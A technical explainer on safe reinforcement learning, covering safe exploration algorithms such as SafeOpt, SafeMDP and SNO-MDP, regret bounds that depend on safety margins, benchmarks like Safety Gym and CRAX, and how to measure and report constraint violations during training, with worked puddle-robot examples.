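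Suppose, as in the MASE example, that the cost is the depth of the water and the limit is 0.5. A square with an estimated depth of 0.3 ± 0.25 has an upper bound of 0.55, so the robot may not enter. It then takes an exact measurement of a neighbouring square that it is allowed to visit, and finds the depth it expected. If the depths of the two squares have a correlation of 0.8, the error margin for the first square shrinks to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its previous size. The new estimate is 0.3 ± 0.15, with an upper bound of 0.45, so the robot may enter.

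The measurement does not always help. If the neighbouring square is 0.1 deeper than expected, the estimate rises to 0.38 and the upper bound is 0.53, so the robot must still stay out. With a correlation of only 0.5, the upper bound would be 0.52 even if the depth were as expected.

The pessimistic safe set contains the states whose upper bound is within the limit, and the agent may enter only these. The optimistic safe set contains every state whose lower bound is within the limit. The square in the example was in the optimistic set from the start, because its lower bound was 0.05. A square with an estimate of 0.8 ± 0.2 is in neither set, so the agent can ignore it.

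This approach would not work with the puddle task's original cost, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a puddle. The designer has to find a quantity, such as depth, that changes gradually and that the robot can measure before it does harm.

### Expanding from a safe start

Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced this kind of expansion in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system's settings without testing an unsafe one. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes how SafeOpt and its successors first work out which settings are safe. Among these, they then identify expanders, which could prove further settings safe if measured, and maximisers, which could turn out to be the best settings. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies a modified version to flying robots. This version uses the model's error margins directly, so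 the designer does not have to supply a Lipschitz constant.

SafeOpt can test any safe setting next, but a robot has to travel to the state it wants to measure. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore combine safe expansion with Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can return. For a cost with limit b, their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats these steps:

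1. Mark a state s as safe if some state s′ in the current safe set has an upper bound u(s′) on its cost such that u(s′) + L · d(s, s′) ≤ b, where d is the distance between the two.
2. Of these states, keep only those that the agent can reach in one step from the current set and from which it can return through safe states.
3. Find the expanders, where the lowest plausible cost would prove at least one more state safe.
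4. Travel to the most uncertain expander by the shortest safe path, measure its cost and update the model.

The algorithm stops when no expanders remain or when it knows the cost of each to within ε.

Suppose the depth changes by at most 0.1 per square and the limit is 0.5. If the robot starts on a square with a depth of 0.1, the next four squares in a row must be safe, because 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. If it measures 0.3 at the fourth square, it can continue for two more. If the sixth has a depth of 0.5, the robot cannot go further in that direction. Safety depends on the constant L, here 0.1, being large enough. If the depth can change by 0.3 per square, the fourth square could be 1.3 deep, and the robot would drive into it because it had classified it as safe.

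Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and the final safe set S satisfies

$$\bar R_{\varepsilon}(S_0) \subseteq S \subseteq \bar R_0(S_0)$$

S₀ is the set of states known to be safe at the start. R̄_ε(S₀) is the set of states that an agent could prove safe by repeatedly expanding S₀ if it knew each cost to within ε, and R̄₀(S₀) is the same set with exact knowledge of the costs. The agent finds every state that it could prove safe at accuracy ε.

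This may still miss the best policy. If a deep channel divides the room, the robot never learns that the far side is dry, even if the goal is there. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the aim of such methods as finding the best option within the largest safe set reachable from the start.

SafeMDP can classify states one at a time because it assumes that every move has a known and certain result and that only the costs are unknown. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that this does not work in general. On a slippery floor, the robot could choose a safe square and slide into an unsafe one.

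### A pendulum that never falls

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes how to expand the safe region of a machine whose motion is partly unknown. In this paper, the safe region is the region of attraction, the set of states from which the current policy brings the machine back to a target, such as the upright position of a pendulum. A better policy can recover from more states, so improving the policy also enlarges the region.

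They find the safe region with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a swinging weight. The region is the set of states where v is at most some constant c. If v falls at the next step from every state in this set except the target, the machine can never leave the set and eventually reaches the target.

A Gaussian process predicts the next value of v. Suppose v is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.7 ± 0.2. The upper bound is 0.9, so v might rise and the state fails the check. If more data narrows the prediction to 0.7 ± 0.05, the upper bound drops to 0.75 and the state passes. The algorithm checks a grid of states, with an extra margin to cover the gaps between them, and chooses the largest c for which every state inside the region passes.

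While exploring, the agent may try an action that moves the pendulum away from upright, as long as the upper bound on the next v is at most c. The current policy can then bring it back. Among these actions, the algorithm picks the one whose outcome is most uncertain.

In the test, the motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The initial policy, which came from a model with too little mass and no friction, could recover it only from small angles. Berkenkamp and colleagues then trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the safe region was larger, the pendulum was much better controlled, and it had never fallen.

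The experiment shows that an agent can improve a neural-network policy without leaving its safe region, but with a weaker guarantee than the full theory provides. The practical algorithm lacks the proof that exploration will be complete. It also uses error margins of two standard deviations, which make each state's check reliable with high probability but don't give the same assurance for all the checks together. The method is also hard to scale. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum described by angle and speed needs 10,000 points, while a machine with six variables needs a trillion.

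### When more safety exploration cannot raise the reward

Mapping the whole safe region can waste time if the agent already knows where the reward is. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address this with SNO-MDP, which Wachi and colleagues later compared with MASE. SNO-MDP first expands the pessimistic safe set and then maximises the reward inside it. An additional rule, ES² ("early stopping of exploration of safety"), decides when to move from expansion to reward:

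1. Imagine that every state in the optimistic set is safe.
2. Give each state that is not yet proven safe the highest plausible reward, and each proven state the lowest.
3. Compute the best policy for this imaginary task.
4. If that policy never leaves the proven region from any state inside it, stop expanding.

Suppose the puddle robot has a proven route worth at least 10. If an unproven route could be worth 11, the robot keeps exploring. If it could be worth at most 9, the robot has no reason to check whether it is safe.

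Unlike early termination, which ends an episode, the ES² rule ends a phase of training. A safety violation does not trigger the rule, and the agent continues from its current state without receiving a terminal reward. Early termination also limits what the agent observes, whereas ES² leaves areas unexplored only when they could not improve the policy.

Wachi and Sui prove that SNO-MDP stays safe with high probability and that ES² preserves its guarantee of near-optimal reward. The guaranteed gap from the optimal reward depends on how uncertain the reward still is when expansion ends. A more practical version, P-ES², accounts for how likely each unproven state is to be safe, but it loses the reward guarantee.

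The methods were tested on a 40-by-30 grid of real Mars terrain, where slopes above 25 degrees were unsafe. An agent that knew all rewards and slopes in advance scored 1.00. SNO-MDP scored 0.49 without early stopping, 0.78 with ES² and 0.81 with P-ES². None of the methods took an unsafe action, so the gain came from spending less time on exploration that did not increase reward. SafeMDP, which does not optimize for reward, scored 0.34. The rewards were randomly generated and the test used a single area, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere.

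### Why exploration needs a margin

A safe starting point can be a policy instead of a set of states. It has to stay below the tolerance with some room to spare, and this margin determines how much the agent can explore. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use a rule from earlier work that chooses at random between the safe policy and a new one at the start of each episode. If the tolerance is C, the safe policy costs at most β and the new one costs at most w, with w above C, the new policy may run with probability

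$$\frac{C - \beta}{w - \beta}$$

Suppose the tolerance is 25 and the upper bound for the new policy is 45.

| Cost of the safe policy | Margin | Share of episodes for the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 24 | 1 | 4.8% |

In each row, the expected cost before the random choice is at most 25. With no margin, the new policy could never run. As the agent learns more, w falls towards the true cost, and a policy that proves to be within the tolerance can run every time.

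Zuo and Stradi call these constraints hard because they hold in every episode, but they limit only the expected cost. If the random choice selects the new policy, that episode may have an expected cost of 45. Tossing a coin to choose between the short and long routes in the puddle room would also count as zero violation.

### How regret grows as the margin shrinks

Zuo and Stradi consider a task in which the rewards can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, while the safety costs come from a fixed distribution. They compare the agent with the best single policy that meets the tolerance. Over T episodes, their algorithm, MA-OPS, has a regret of at most

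$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}\right)$$

Here d is the margin of the policy known at the start, and ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve. Õ hides logarithmic factors and, in this form, the size of the task. MA-OPS first searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 while keeping every episode's expected cost within the tolerance. It then uses this policy as its new safe policy, so a small d slows only the search.

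An earlier algorithm, S-OPS, keeps its original safe policy throughout, and Zuo and Stradi prove a bound of order √T/d for it. The next table compares the two for a million episodes and ρ = 0.1, but it leaves out the hidden factors, so only how the numbers grow is meaningful.

| Initial margin d | S-OPS | MA-OPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

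Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that meets the constraints in every episode can improve the MA-OPS bound's dependence on T, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. The term 1/(dρ) arises because a cautious agent learns little in each episode. For example, two environments might differ only in which of two actions is safe. A policy that is safe in both can give these actions a total probability of only about d/ρ. Each try yields about ρ² of information, so an episode yields about dρ, and telling the environments apart takes about 1/(dρ) episodes.

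### When zero violations are possible

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends such guarantees to agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. The aim is to find a safe Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other safe policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The paper's algorithm, CSTRL, also mixes new policies with a known safe one. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the limits on expected cost, whether a limit applies to a whole episode or to a single step.

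After T episodes, the gap to the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For a limit on the total cost of an H-step episode, the part of the bound that depends on the margin is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\left(\frac{H}{C - \beta}\right)^2$$

With 100 steps, a tolerance of 25 and a safe policy whose safety cost is 20, the squared factor is 400. If the policy's safety cost is 24, the factor is 10,000. Halving the margin multiplies this part of the bound by four, so returning it to its previous value takes 16 times as many episodes. A second algorithm, PF-CSTRL, explores only once, without being given the user's weighting of the goals, and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting.

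What the designer knows beforehand determines whether zero violations are possible:

| Known at the start | Violations in Li and colleagues' analysis |
|---|---|
| A safe policy with a margin, and its cost | None |
| A safe policy with a margin, but not its cost | None; the agent first runs this policy to estimate its cost |
| Neither | A total that does not grow with the number of episodes |

Zuo and Stradi report a similar result for CV-OPS, an earlier algorithm that starts without a safe policy. Its total violation is of order 1/ρ⁴, however long training lasts. For ρ = 0.1, that is 10,000, ignoring the factors hidden by the order notation. A total that stops growing may be acceptable when violations cause only minor wear on a machine, but not when a single one could be fatal.

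### Continuous tasks and neural networks

These algorithms for regret and multiple goals keep separate statistics for each state and action, so their proofs do not extend to a robot with continuous sensor readings. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed SBSRL for that case. It draws many possible models of the machine's motion from a Gaussian process and adjusts them as data arrives. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted return that meets two conditions:

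- Its expected cost is within a slightly lowered tolerance under every sampled model.
- It visits states and actions whose outcomes are uncertain enough to be worth learning about.

The second condition makes no difference if the policy with the highest return is already informative. SOOPER instead adds an uncertainty bonus, whose size the designer has to tune. When no safe policy meets the second condition, SBSRL stops exploring and returns the best safe policy it has found. Like ES², this rule ends exploration instead of an episode, but it depends on how much is left to learn, not on whether learning it would raise the reward.

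Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the tolerance in every episode. They assume that a policy with a margin Δ exists under all the initial models. They also prove that exploration ends by the first episode n for which

$$n \ge K\,\frac{\gamma_{nH}^{3}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

and that the final policy is then within ε of the best one reachable by gradual, safe changes. K depends on the task, H is the number of steps per episode, and γ measures how much there is to learn from nH observations. If γ hardly grows, halving ε takes about four times as many episodes.

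The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be within a distance ζ of the truth, and it lowers the tolerance by ζ√m · H² · c_max/σ to cover the difference. Here m is the number of state variables, c_max is the highest cost per step and σ is the size of the random disturbances. With m = 4, H = 100, c_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, the tolerance falls by 200,000ζ. A margin of 5 therefore requires a sampled model accurate to 0.000025. Finding one could take a very large number of samples. The researchers report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those runs.

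In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its safety limit in every training episode. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks, which supports checking all the sampled models.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' safety proof covers neural-network policies whose outputs do not change too abruptly, because a Gaussian process still supplies the error margins. Replacing the Gaussian process with neural networks is harder. Neural networks scale to more complex machines, but there is no proof that their error margins contain the true values.

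Vignola and colleagues tested this approach on a real remote-controlled race car with 45 input values, using an ensemble of neural networks first trained on recorded drives. Over three training runs, the car earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within its cost limit, while a version that used only the ensemble's average estimate had higher costs during training. This is encouraging evidence that the approach works with models other than Gaussian processes, but the guarantee does not cover these runs. Someone also had to reset the car between episodes.

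## Measuring whether training was safe

When researchers write that an agent stayed within its limit, they may mean its final policy's average cost, its average cost over all of training, or its cost in every episode. Suppose the puddle robot takes the short route for 500 episodes and the long route for the next 500. Its final policy is within the tolerance, and so is its average cost over training, which is exactly 1, but half of its episodes exceeded the tolerance.

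### Safety Gym and the cost rate

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym so that researchers could compare methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box into place. The robot is a point that can turn and drive, a car with two driven wheels or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The dangers vary by task and include hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and the wrong buttons. Combining the three robots, three kinds of task and two levels of danger gives 18 constrained tasks. Nine more tasks have no dangers, so researchers can check that an agent can complete the task itself. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent cannot memorise one safe path.

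By default, each step with any unsafe contact has a cost of 1. Safety Gym itself sets no tolerance. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments, in episodes of 1,000 steps, and many later papers use the same number. They recommend reporting the final policy's average return, its average cost, and the cost rate over the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total number of training steps}}$$

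An agent that averages a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode has a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. Ray and colleagues include costs within the tolerance because they argue that equal total costs usually mean equal risk. Readers can also use the rate to compare training runs of different lengths.

The cost rate has two acknowledged weaknesses. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and averaging over a long run can hide a dangerous start. Suppose an agent trains for 10 million steps, with a cost rate of 0.1 in the first million and 0.01 afterwards. Its overall rate is 0.019, which is below the target, although its first 1,000 episodes had an average cost of 100, four times the tolerance.

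### Does CPO or a Lagrangian method keep to the tolerance?

In the original CPO experiments, CPO kept closer to its limits than a Lagrangian method did, but Ray and colleagues found the opposite. The table gives their averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs per task, as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's result.

| Method | Return | Final cost above the tolerance | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
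| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO, and they infer that their tasks are harder than those in the original CPO experiments. They also left out the learned safety margin that CPO had in most of the original experiments. They tuned the settings by hand and warn against treating the scores as the best each method can achieve.

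The Lagrangian agents gave up a lot of return to meet the tolerance. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met it but had a normalised return of 0.0, so it wasn't doing the task. Ray and colleagues also expect methods that discard old experience to have trouble lowering the cost rate, because these agents must keep encountering danger to learn about it.

Later results make CPO look less weak by comparison. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of method on 20 navigation tasks, again with a limit of 25. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each kept their average cost within the limit on 8 tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on 14. TRPO-Lagrangian is the closest comparison because CPO is also built on TRPO. On six running tasks with a speed limit, CPO met the limit on all six, PPO-Lagrangian on five and TRPO-Lagrangian on four. According to the paper's text, all the constrained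 methods met the limit on these tasks, but its table contradicts this.

Different implementations of the same algorithm can also give different results. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid running task. The average cost was 2.38 times the limit with one, 0.79 times with another and 0.01 times with the third, whose agent earned almost no reward. A claim that one method is safer than another therefore needs results from more than one implementation, or at least evidence that the implementation reproduces earlier results.

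### What later benchmarks changed

Safety-Gymnasium (Ji and colleagues) replaced Safety Gym's outdated link to its physics simulator and added new robots, the speed-limit tasks, multi-agent tasks and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. *GUARD* also extends Safety Gym. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) added repeatable disturbances to the robot's commands, sensor readings and physical properties, so that researchers can test whether a policy stays safe when conditions change. Its tasks also allow comparisons with traditional control methods.

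The newest of these benchmarks runs entirely on a graphics processor. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report that it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest. This speed let them do ten training runs of 500 million steps for each method on eight tasks with three levels of difficulty. They call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and level.

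| Method | Share with a safe average cost | Times it had the highest return among safe methods |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed cost penalty | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 25% | 1 |
| PPO without a constraint | 12% | 2 |

CRPO has no multiplier. It improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise. No method came first on both measures. Sauté RL's score shows that results from a few tasks may not hold on others, because all of its test episodes stayed within the limit on the pendulum. Learning from camera images was harder, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned a useful policy from them even at the easiest level.

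Tomilin and colleagues also measured how the number of training runs affects the uncertainty of an average score. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the average with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Three runs can also agree by chance, which makes a result look more certain than it is. General settings can matter more than the safety method. On a box-pushing task, lowering one ordinary PPO setting raised the returns of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them ahead of FOCOPS.

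A final score can also depend on when training ended, because the cost of Lagrangian agents oscillates, especially near the limit, as Liu, Zhang and Cong note in *SGPC* (2026). It therefore helps to look at the cost over the last part of training as well as the final value. Methods with similar final results can also differ in how safe they were during training. In a one-room task in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the seven best methods all reliably found the goal after about 250,000 steps, but they differed widely in how often they had reached it safely during training.

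### What an average cost hides

Three policies for the puddle robot can have the same average cost but very different violations. The first always takes the middle route. The second takes the short route in half its episodes and the long route in the rest. The third normally stays dry, but in one episode out of ten it gets lost and drives through ten puddles.

| Policy | Mean cost | Violation rate | Mean excess over all episodes |
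|---|---|---|---|
| Always middle | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Half short, half long | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Occasionally lost | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |

The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost goes above the tolerance. The mean excess is the average of max(0, G − C), where G is the cost of an episode and C the tolerance. They are related by

$$\text{mean excess} = \text{violation rate} \times \text{average excess in the violating episodes}$$

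A method can halve its violation rate without reducing the mean excess if each remaining violation is twice as large. This happened in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, November 2026), which tested agents whose networks stay fixed after training. These agents adapt to an unfamiliar task by taking their own history of actions, rewards and costs as input. One method, Safe AD, learns to imitate the histories of a teacher that adapts to each task. The other, A-Lag, also makes costly actions less likely and adjusts the strength of this correction after every episode.

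The agents had to stay under a speed limit that they could discover only by incurring costs. Each test had its own cost budget, drawn at random between 0 and 15, so the mean cost alone was not enough to determine how often the agents exceeded the budget.

| Task and method | Violation rate | Average excess per violation | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, A-Lag | 0.184 | about 12 | about 2.2 |
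| Ant, Safe AD | 0.356 | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 0.158 | about 13 | about 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 0.123 | about 20 | about 2.5 |

On Ant, A-Lag is the safer choice if every violation does the same damage, for example because an operator has to shut the machine down. If damage is proportional to the excess, the two methods do about the same amount. If damage grows with the square of the excess, A-Lag does roughly twice as much damage as the other method (0.184 × 12² compared with 0.356 × 6²), ignoring the variation between violations. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost and the lower mean excess but exceeded its budget more often.

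A low violation rate can also come from an agent that does nothing useful. In a grid world with a hidden goal, a third method, CDT, violated its budget least often, in 10.8% of episodes, but its final return was only 0.010 because it never learned to find the goal. Kwon and colleagues trained each method three times, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

### Long stretches of unsafe steps

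Twenty brief touches of a hazard and one stay of 20 steps inside it have the same cost. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is usually more harmful and also less informative, because the agent learns little about where the boundary lies. They measure it as follows:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
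2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Average the batch values separately for the early, middle and late thirds of training, either over all batches or only over the worst ones.

The result is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). On the short route, the puddle robot enters puddles at steps 3 and 4 of 6, so its longest run is 2 steps and the value is 2/6 = 0.33. If the puddles were at steps 2 and 5 instead, the total cost would be the same, but the value would be 1/6 = 0.17.

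In one test, an agent had to get as close as possible to a point inside a forbidden circle. The test compared CPO with WCSAC, a version of soft actor-critic that limits the average cost of the worst episodes. Both had a cost rate of 0.11 on the hardest level, but late in training the EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. With episodes of 50 steps, these values correspond to about 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row.

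The measure depends on batch size, because the worst of ten episodes is normally worse than a single episode. CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, yet CPO still scored lower, so the difference between them is probably real. Unequal batches could make other comparisons misleading, so researchers should use equal ones.

The EMCC also needs to be read together with the cost. On the same level, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training, at 0.19, because it took the shortest path, through the forbidden circle. Its final cost was 9, above the limit of 5.

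### How stopping distorts comparisons

A stopped episode has less time to accumulate cost, so stopping can make an agent look safer without changing its behaviour. Suppose the tolerance is 25 and an agent touches a hazard once every 20 steps, wherever it is, over a million steps of training.

| When episodes end | Episodes | Cost per episode | Episodes above 25 | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
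| After 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 50 | All | 0.05 |
| When the cost exceeds 25 | 1,923 | 26 | All | 0.05 |
| At the first cost | 50,000 | 1 | None | 0.05 |

The agent touches a hazard 50,000 times in each case. The last row has one-fiftieth the cost per episode of the first and a violation rate of zero, but its cost per step is the same, so training was no safer.

Eckel and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated hopper whose episodes end when it falls. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, a soft actor-critic method with a barrier on cost, but its episodes were also much shorter. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC was higher (0.85 compared with 0.76), and Eckel and colleagues concluded that SAC-LB explored more safely at this stage. That evidence is weak because TRPO-Lagrangian again had ten episodes per batch and SAC-LB had one. Over all of training, TRPO-Lagrangian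 had a far lower cost per step (0.17 compared with 0.73).

Cost per step is also incomplete, because it depends on where in the episode the danger lies. On the short route, the puddle robot has a cost of 2 in six steps, or 0.33 per step. If the supervisor stops it at the second puddle, it has the same cost in four steps, or 0.5 per step. The robot still enters both puddles, but the stop removes two dry steps from the average. The EMCC rises from 0.33 to 0.5 for the same reason. A report on a run with stops should therefore include total cost as well as cost per step.

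The number of stops matters because resets have their own drawbacks, and stopping at the first cost leads to 50,000 resets in the table above. The report should also state how much cost the agent incurred before each stop and whether harm continued afterwards.

The average return should include stopped episodes. Suppose the puddle robot finishes the long route in 60% of episodes, with a return of 10, and the supervisor stops it on the short route in the other 40%, with a return of −4. Its average return is 4.4, but a researcher who counts only finished episodes would report 10. The average should exclude the terminal reward, because that reward is a training signal and not a measure of how well the robot did its job.

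Finally, the researcher should test the trained policy with the stop switched off, in a simulator or somewhere a violation does no harm. Otherwise the stop can hide an unsafe policy, as it probably did in the OmniSafe tests where the cost was exactly 25.00. If the stop will stay on in normal use, the researcher should also test with it on to measure the risk of the whole system. The test with it off then measures the risk if the stop fails.

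### What zero violations can prove

A test without violations limits the true violation rate but cannot establish that it is zero. If the rate is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

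If 300 training episodes pass without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate per episode is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation in 300 episodes raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

Many published tests are smaller. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a common procedure in which a policy counts as safe if its average cost over 60 test episodes, 20 from each of three training runs, is within the limit. Even if none of those episodes contained a violation, the true violation rate could be about 5%.

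The calculation does not apply to training episodes, because they are not independent tests of one policy. The policy changes after every update, so 300 safe episodes may come from dozens of different policies, none of which is the one that acts next. Learning can also create new dangers, as it did when the ant in the CPO experiments learned to run. Researchers can count exactly how many violations occurred during training, but to estimate the final policy's risk they have to freeze it and test it on new episodes.

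A thousand test episodes of one policy measure that policy well, but finding out whether the method reliably produces safe policies requires repeated training runs. If three out of three runs produce a safe policy, the method could still fail in up to 63% of runs at 95% confidence, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. With ten out of ten, the upper limit is 26%.

The test conditions also have to match the conditions in which the agent will work. If all 300 episodes start from the same position on a dry floor, the 1% limit applies only to that start and that floor. It also covers only violations that the cost signal records.

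### A short checklist

- Did the tolerance apply to an average, to each episode or to each step?
- What was the total cost over all of training, including the earliest episodes and any data collected beforehand?
- What were the violation rate, the mean excess and the largest single violation?
- How long did the agent stay unsafe at a time?
- If episodes were cut short, what were the cost per step, the number of stops and the cost before each one?
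- Does the return include stopped episodes, and did the agent complete its task?
- How did the final policy behave with the stop, shield or fallback switched off?
- How many training runs and independent test episodes support the result, and did the authors report every run?
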